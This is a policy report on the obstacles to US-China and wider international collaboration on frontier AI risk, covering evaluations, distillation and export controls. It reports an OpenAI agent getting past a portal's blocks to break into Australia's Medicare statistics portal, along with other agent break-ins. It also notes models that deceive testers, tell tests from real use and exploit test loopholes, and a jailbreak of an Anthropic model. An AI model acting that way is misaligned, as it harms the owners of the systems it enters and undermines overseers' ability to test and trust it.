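# Why international scientific collaboration on frontier AI risk is hard

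## What does scientific collaboration on frontier AI risk involve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert questions in science and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. Researchers in many countries study how they could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. International scientific collaboration on frontier AI risk is the part of this work that researchers do together across borders, such as testing the same model or warning each other about a failure. Governments have endorsed this collaboration in principle since November 2023, when the Bletchley Declaration, issued after an AI safety summit in England, described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Actual collaboration has lagged well behind, partly because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China,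 are also rivals.

### A break-in from abroad

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent hacked into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human involvement. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age reconstructed these events in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

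The damage was slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate figures on healthcare use, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the case shows how little a country can do alone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the portal had blocked the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way round the blocks. A company in another country controlled the decisions that could have prevented the attempt, about which safeguards to switch on and how closely to watch the agent.

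OpenAI also decided whether to tell anyone about the breach. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. It emailed the Australians on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next day. Australia's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, heard about the breach nine days after the email. The Standard reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion.

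Albanese's government plans to make such reports compulsory through legislation in 2027. That would help, but officials would still depend on what a foreign company knows and hands over. The European Union's AI Act already lets it investigate and fine AI developers. Even so, the European Commission had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask whether a series of other agent break-ins in 2026 had affected organisations in Europe, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

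### The risks people usually mean

Cyberattack risk is the risk that AI finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, either at the direction of a criminal or a state or, as in Australia, without anyone intending it. Biological and chemical risk is the risk that a model gives people without specialist training enough help to make a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no reliable way to regain it. The AI Act covers all three, along with nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

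The evidence for these three risks is uneven. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite companies' own security analyses showing that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Loss of control is the most contested of the three. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with one Chinese lead and one based in Britain, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) put it among risks with potentially far-reaching consequences whose triggers remain poorly understood. They rank crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns today. Scientists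 who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore still disagree about what to study together.

### Testing a model, and who holds it

Most joint work in this field centers on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. Testers might score how far a model gets in breaking into a practice computer network, or check whether its answers would get a beginner past the hard steps of a laboratory procedure. The results matter most when a developer has already set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers agreed safeguards or a halt.

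Evaluations are becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. This is one scientific reason for testers in different countries to compare results, since a model that exploits loopholes in one team's test may fail to do so in another's. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models, and it found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved deceptively and did harmful things during testing (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*).

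The tests an outsider can run on a model depend on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and answers requests that users send in. It can monitor those requests, refuse some of them, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterward.

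Open weights make research across borders easier, because a laboratory in Nairobi or Seoul can examine the model's internals without asking permission. They also weaken national precautions. Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* includes a warning that bad actors can easily strip open-weight models of their safeguards against hacking. IISD, in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, noted that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and to trace. Bengio (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If a government makes its own companies restrict a dangerous ability, the same ability may be available in a foreign open-weight model some months later.

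Collaboration also has a defensive side. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not rely on an American model for the forensic work afterwards and used an open-weight one from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

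People use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" loosely, but the differences matter when judging what governments have done. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as parties acknowledging shared views, or agreeing on common goals and pursuing them independently and in parallel. It defines collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly, and uses cooperation to cover both.

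The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 is an example of coordination. In it, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intention to guide AI towards good uses, but did not commit to any joint activity. An example of collaboration is a research and testing exercise that staff from the American and British AI safety institutes carried out together. Scholars have not settled on definitions of these terms. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for instance, use "coordinated governance" for an arrangement that includes shared evidence about risks and cooperation on responding to incidents, which is much more than coordination in the narrower sense.

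The weaker form still has some value. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange just enough to do it better. He thinks binding agreements between them are probably out of reach for now.

### Why rivals might do it at all

Allies need little persuading to work together. Bucknall and colleagues use game theory to argue that rivals also have reason to cooperate on risks that none of them can manage alone, most clearly when the harm crosses borders. American and Chinese authorities have agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency for this reason.

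A Cold War example is closer to the AI problem. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were also safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident. Sharing the designs was possible because both sides plainly gained and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state that found a reliable way to stop AI systems copying and improving themselves without human approval could similarly share it, provided that doing so gave away no commercial or security secrets.

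Agents add a newer reason, the chance that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* what would happen if the next American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the same point and thought the danger was greater when the two countries trusted each other less.

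However, countries with a common interest in avoiding accidents still have an interest in winning. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a government that believes this may reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of a foreign accident rather than help a competitor catch up. It may also expect the competitor to look after its own safety. Sheehan partly agrees, since he expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. He still favors talks because he thinks leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume it does none, and will race harder as a result.

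### Who takes part, and what they could share

University researchers do most of the cooperation that governments don't arrange. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese academics work together more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has supplied more foreign co-authors to American AI safety researchers than any other country, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors. These researchers usually collaborate for ordinary reasons, such as a colleague abroad knowing something useful.

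Company researchers build the most capable models and see their failures first. Their employers sometimes cooperate abroad to gain markets or talent. Microsoft, for example, opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a method that greatly advanced the field. AI safety institutes, which sit between companies and governments, can test models in ways that universities seldom can and pass warnings to ministers. Diplomats, who have no technical knowledge of their own to share, negotiate the terms on which the other groups may share theirs.

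| What could cross a border | Who usually holds it | What a partner abroad could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | University and company researchers | Check the findings and build on them |
| Test methods | Institutes, companies, some universities | Run the same evaluation on models at home |
| Test results | Institutes and companies | Prepare for a dangerous ability before it spreads |
| Model access | Companies, or anyone if the weights are open | Test a foreign model directly, ideally before release |
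| Incident reports | Companies first, then governments | Look for the same failure or intrusion in their own systems |
| Staff | All of these bodies | Learn the practical skill that papers leave out |

Incident reports are the least settled of these, because experts differ on which events count. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count an event as an AI incident if it leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down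 a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, typically academics, think-tank researchers and former officials. Officials speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Outside experts can speculate and admit ignorance, but their conclusions bind nobody. Sheehan would use the official American-Chinese dialogue on AI for more sensitive exchanges and Track 2 for less sensitive subjects.

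Some bodies don't fit neatly under any of these labels. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated experts to advise on Bengio and colleagues' report. Its independent writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations.

### The basic difficulty

Useful joint work often requires knowledge that states and companies guard. For example, to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators need questions about the steps that matter and an answer key. A foreign institute could do little without this material, which would also be valuable to anyone trying to make the pathogen. Bucknall and colleagues list evaluations for biological, chemical and nuclear abilities among the kinds of safety research that can leak national security information.

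Sheehan sees the same problem in testing generally, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He would give even an adversary a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can yet measure safety or capability that precisely, and the two governments would have to agree on the estimate. If the technical exchange looked too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss their broad approaches to testing instead, which is safer, though each side would learn less.

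Companies face a similar problem when they share information about incidents. A full account of how an agent escaped its test environment would let others close the same hole, but it would also reveal the company's internal systems and a working method of attack. Triolo thinks how long the American-Chinese channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the danger varies greatly between areas of safety research, and that verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system without taking the other side's word, may be among the safer places for rivals to begin.

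## What could a rival gain from joint safety research?

A government that takes AI risk seriously may still refuse to study it with a rival, because the rival could use what it learned to its own advantage, even after leaving the project. The country with the stronger models and better tests would probably contribute more than it gained. Every country would benefit from a lower risk of accidents, including those that contributed nothing. Even Sheehan, who favours exchange, notes that technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China, so at first most of the knowledge would flow to China.

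Bucknall and colleagues divide this objection into four risks. Joint work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They wrote the list to help researchers cooperate safely, but a security official could use it to argue against cooperating.

### How safety work can help the other side

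Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how safety research can speed up AI in general. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers valued the method because it could teach a model preferences that nobody knew how to write down as rules. It also made models much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it for the models behind ChatGPT. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a technique with a capability externality, meaning a gain in a model's general ability as a side effect of safety research. If American and Chinese scientists had developed RLHF together as a safety project, they would have given each other an important part of the method for building a commercial chatbot.

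Such side effects are hard to spot in advance because researchers have trouble telling safety and capability apart. *Safetywashing* (2024) scored dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks and on general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose and fell with general ability. A developer could often improve those scores by building a bigger model, so a government cannot take a higher safety score as evidence that a technique is harmless to share. The paper does not prove that safety research makes models more capable, since the effect it measured ran mostly from capability to safety scores.

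Gains that reach every country equally don't change their ranking, so a leading state worries more about gains that only the follower still needs. Evaluation research can produce such gains because testers must draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, to learn the worst it can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This instruction significantly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A partner who learned a similar technique in a joint testing exercise could improve its own model the same day, without any new training.

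A rival could also gain trained researchers. American firms' joint ventures in China significantly strengthened the Chinese technology industry. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's laboratory there, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Microsoft's laboratory was not set up for safety research, but a joint safety laboratory would train people in much the same way.

A rival could also learn secrets about things other than AI. Suppose two countries want to estimate how much damage an AI system could do by hacking a country's digital infrastructure. A serious estimate requires knowing how that infrastructure fits together and where it is weak, which an attacker would also want to know. The researchers could use an invented network instead, but then each government would learn less about its own exposure.

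Sabotage is the most direct danger. A partner could hide a backdoor, which gives it secret access, in software that both countries install. It could also use computers lent for safety experiments to build something harmful. Bucknall and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a partner helps design the tool that checks compliance with an agreement and plants a flaw that later lets that partner fake compliance. They suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults in it. That would catch careless sabotage, though a state's best hackers might still get a flaw past reviewers.

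### Rating four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification, evaluations, protocols and infrastructure against these risks. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. The table gives the ratings.

| Kind of research | Faster progress everywhere | Relative gain for the rival | Other secrets exposed | Opening for sabotage |
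|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because the parties mostly write down what they all already know. Still, states and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite, as an exception, Chinese actors who pushed standards through an international telecommunications body and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. Verification is also relatively safe, since the two sides can agree beforehand which facts to check and keep everything else hidden. The remaining risks are that inspectors see things they were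 not sent to see, such as a data centre's security systems, and that the verification tools are rigged.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and connecting it to existing national systems may reveal how those systems work. But if both countries use the same cluster, each is more likely to notice when the other uses it for something else, which is why Bucknall and colleagues put the relative gain no higher than "minimal to moderate".

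Evaluations are hard to collaborate on mainly because, as with the pathogen questions, the most important tests draw on guarded knowledge. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Joint testing may require giving the partner privileged access to the model, although Bucknall and colleagues think a partner who abused this access would probably leave traces.

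The specific topic can matter more than the research area it belongs to. Testing whether a model produces false or biased text reveals no weapons knowledge. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably exposes no national secrets, even though it counts as infrastructure. A government that ruled out all "evaluations" would lose much harmless work. If it approved all "verification", it could give inspectors access to places it would later wish it had kept closed.

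These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from basic game theory and past cases of cooperation, and did not measure what any rival had gained from an actual project. They don't claim their list of risks is complete. All 22 gave affiliations in Europe or North America, and a panel from an intelligence agency or a Chinese institute might have rated the same work quite differently. No rating in the table is higher than "moderate", so an official who thinks one leaked technique could decide a war would reject the scale as well as the scores.

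They also acknowledged leaving out the benefits, which limits what anyone can conclude from the table. Protocols may score well partly because sharing them transfers little new knowledge, in which case the gain could also be small. Tests for biological weapons abilities are riskier to share, but they might prevent far more harm. A government needs to know both the risks and the benefits before it can decide, and Sheehan's example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is a rough attempt to estimate both.

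### Is 25 percent safer worth 2 percent more capable?

In Sheehan's example, the percentage for safety is more than twelve times the percentage for capability. But the two percentages measure different things, so their ratio alone is not enough to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. A 25% reduction in a tiny risk may be worth less than 2% of an enormous advantage.

It is also unclear whether "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer harmful answers on a test or a quarter less chance of a disaster, and a technique could achieve the first without the second. Researchers could make some progress by training two copies of a model, one with the technique and one without, and comparing their safety and general ability. Given the results in *Safetywashing*, they would have to choose safety tests whose scores do not rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

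Suppose that they managed it. The following rule is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works. Share the technique if

r × p × D > g × V

The left side is the yearly harm you can expect to avoid, where r is the share by which the technique cuts the risk of an accident, p is the yearly chance of an accident in the rival's system that harms you, and D is the damage you would suffer. The right side is the yearly advantage you give up, where g is the share of your lead that you lose by sharing and V is the lead's yearly value to you.

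Suppose we take Sheehan's figures as r = 0.25 and g = 0.02, with p = 0.02 (one accident in fifty years), D = $400 billion and V = $100 billion. The left side is 0.25 × 0.02 × $400 billion = $2 billion, and the right side is 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion. The government should therefore be indifferent, even though the technique does more than twelve times as much for safety as for capability. A change in p or V would tip the decision.

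| Case | p | V | Harm avoided per year | Advantage lost per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Even |
| Accident more likely | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | Share |
| Accident less likely | 0.5% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Withhold |
| Lead worth more | 2% | $500 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | Withhold |
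| Lead worth less | 2% | $25 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Share |

Two officials could therefore agree about the technique and still disagree about sharing it. Laboratory experiments could in principle narrow down r and g. D is a guess, but economists can at least estimate the cost of comparable disasters, such as a pandemic or a long power failure. Nobody has measured p or V, because no AI catastrophe has happened that would give a rate and no market puts a price on a national lead in AI.

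Economists who model the race have to assume these quantities as well. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during an 18-month dash at full speed, a figure from another group's worked example, and uses 25 percent as a lower case. Gan also assumes that the weight of the prize is one half, and states that the numbers are a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The results depend on these assumptions. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and following a common speed rule. In the 25 percent case, it closes 69 percent. Even 25 percent is about eight times the 18-month risk implied by a 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe.

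The rule is also unreliable when D or V is extremely large. Someone who thinks an accident could end civilisation can set D so high that the rule almost always favours sharing, while someone who takes literally Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" can set V so high that it never does. In both cases, they are multiplying that enormous value by a number they cannot estimate.

A more practical weakness is that the rule assumes the rival will use the technique. A rival could keep the part that makes models more capable and skip the rest, in which case g would be a loss and r would be zero. The small capability gain might make rivals more likely to adopt the technique. Companies adopted RLHF widely because it made their products better. A technique that made a model safer but slightly worse would be the least risky to share, but rivals would also be the least likely to use it.

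### The quarrel over distillation

American officials who suspect that China would exploit shared research point to distillation, which they say Chinese companies have already used. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers, without needing the strong model's weights.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign actors of running such campaigns on an industrial scale. He warned that distillation can also strip out a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S.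 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting about 28.8 million outputs in roughly six weeks.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency. It described how each of six Chinese firms had disguised its requests, for example by routing them through resellers that hide users' locations. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording is cautious, since knowing about the campaigns falls well short of directing them.

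China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In a translation published as Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called the charges baseless and distillation "a neutral technical method" used by developers everywhere. It said American companies had, by their own published accounts, distilled Chinese models extensively, and it accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, but said it was still willing to hold the planned talks on AI. The ministry had answered similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied then that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.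 Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design, Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

The flat denial is hard to sustain. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that researchers and companies were training models on American models' answers, and that officials encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper. But the same investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also reports that distillation is legal and common elsewhere and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. American firms use it too, especially for smaller models. The American complaint is stronger when it concerns false accounts and breaches of companies' terms of use. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,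 an American think tank, says in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". That goes too far if distillation passes on only part of what a model can do.

An anonymous source close to Anthropic told the New York Post that China was six to nine months behind the United States and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. Anthropic has an interest in a large figure, and nobody has published a calculation behind this one. If it is roughly right, distillation, which relies on ordinary questions typed into public products, has cut the United States' lead by at least half. Sheehan's technique, at 2 percent of an 18-month lead, would shorten it by about 11 days.

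Safety research seems to leak little by that comparison, but the dispute has still made sharing harder. In June, Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published an argument that the government must stop extracted abilities from reaching the Chinese military, whatever the companies' commercial losses. An official who accepts this will look hard at any Chinese request for access to a model. Testers also behave much like distillers. They send a model thousands of difficult questions, try to draw out its reasoning and keep the answers. Anthropic already blocks users in China, so a Chinese institute that wanted to test Claude would have to get the company's permission or hide its identity.

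The agencies' advice also complicates testing from abroad. They suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. If a company failed to recognise a foreign institute as legitimate, the institute could publish results based on altered answers, and neither side could easily find out.

Distillation can also strengthen the case for sharing safety methods. If Kratsios is right that copying removes guardrails, some Chinese models may have American abilities without American safeguards, which would raise p, the chance of an accident. Distillation also lowers g if the rival can get most of the capability in a safety technique by querying public models. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai instead read the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, particularly in open-source models.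 On that view, the accusations are a tool of competition, and more exchange on safety would do little to end them.

So far the quarrel has not stopped the two governments from talking. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over distillation in July. In November he said that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such testing falls under evaluations, one of the two harder areas in Bucknall and colleagues' ratings. Confidence may explain part of this, since a government that believes its lead is secure has less to fear from sharing a little of what it knows. In September Bessent had told an audience that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*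 (2026).

### The danger of an unsafe rival

The main argument for sharing safety research is that a rival's unsafe system is a threat. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal came from a friendly country. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could enter an American hospital's network just as easily, even if China were behind in the AI race. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of theft.

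Keeping a rival behind may also make it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which they chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how states behave, but it suggests a risk of withholding that the sharing rule leaves out, since a rival that falls further behind may raise its own p.

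Theoretical work points in a similar direction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that might agree to slow down, and finds that matched safety research on both sides makes the agreement more valuable and secretly racing for the lead less tempting. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan adds that real releases come late and incomplete and also reach foreign rivals, so the result does not give security officials a reason to publish everything. It does suggest that a technique leaking to everyone may do less damage than the same technique leaking to one competitor.

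A serious security objection is that joint research could make military AI reliable enough for a rival to use. Commanders hesitate to depend on a system that might fail or turn on its users, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. A method that stopped a Chinese model from misbehaving could therefore also make the Chinese military willing to use it. This problem was milder when the United States decided to share nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, because the locks did not make warheads more powerful. With AI, the same training may make a system both safer and more useful to a military. This is a reason to share methods that prevent accidents without making a system more dependable in combat, although researchers may struggle to identify them.

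The United States could also learn from China. Sheehan thinks the American lead in tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed, given how inventive Chinese researchers have been with much less computing power. He also thinks American officials could learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing without copying its censorship. A country that refuses to share safety research now may later need its rival's help.

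Talks also let each side see what the other is doing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it has failed. She asked whether they wanted to lose the ability to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her published remarks describe fairly closely what Chinese officials would have to fear from a joint project with Americans.

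## How does national security law limit what researchers may share?

A government worried about what a rival might learn can use existing laws. In the United States, export controls determine which foreigners may receive unpublished technical knowledge, and classification determines who may see it at all. China has both kinds of law. In June 2026, the American government used export controls to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone.

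### When knowledge counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover nearly everything that is in the United States or originated there. This includes software and "technology", which in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An exporter needs a licence only if another provision requires one, usually because the item is on the department's control list or because of who will receive it and what they will use it for.

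Information can become an export without leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague has therefore exported it to China. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born. A similar rule applies abroad, so a British laboratory might need American permission to show controlled American technology to a visiting researcher from India.

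Companies can normally read these rules in advance, but BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell an individual company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. One ground for such a letter, according to BIS, is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department had already used the letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

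### The exemption for open research

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts information that is already public and the results of fundamental research. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exemption applies before publication, so a scientist who intends to publish can send a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers.

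The exemption covers the results of research but not the materials used to produce them. A university team that studies the inner workings of a closed model can publish its findings freely, but the regulations still apply to the weights the developer lent it, including when the team shows them to a foreign doctoral student. Results that a company chooses to keep private are also subject to the regulations. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exemption if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A sponsor who insists on an all-American team as a precaution may therefore bring the results under export control.

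| Safety work | Position under American export rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A paper, test or piece of software that anyone can download | Exempt, with narrow exceptions such as some encryption software |
| A draft for a foreign co-author, intended for publication | Exempt |
| Results that a company keeps proprietary | Covered if they contain controlled technology |
| Weights of an open model | Exempt as published |
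| Weights of a closed model | Covered, but no entry on the control list names them |
| Questions sent to a closed or unreleased model | Traditionally not an export, though the June 2026 letter treated access as one |
| Unpublished results with detailed weapons information | Covered by these or stricter rules, and possibly classified |

Even lawyers have been confused about whether export controls cover closed weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. The Commerce Department later stopped enforcing the rule, but it remained law, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's watchdog agency. Several commentators still wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule in 2025. A new rule removed the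 control on weights on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce can still restrict a particular company's weights by letter.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the American government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

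Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the bypass a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws.

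On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either of two models available to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but gave no evidence for it. His legal basis was the power to send "is informed" letters and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before.

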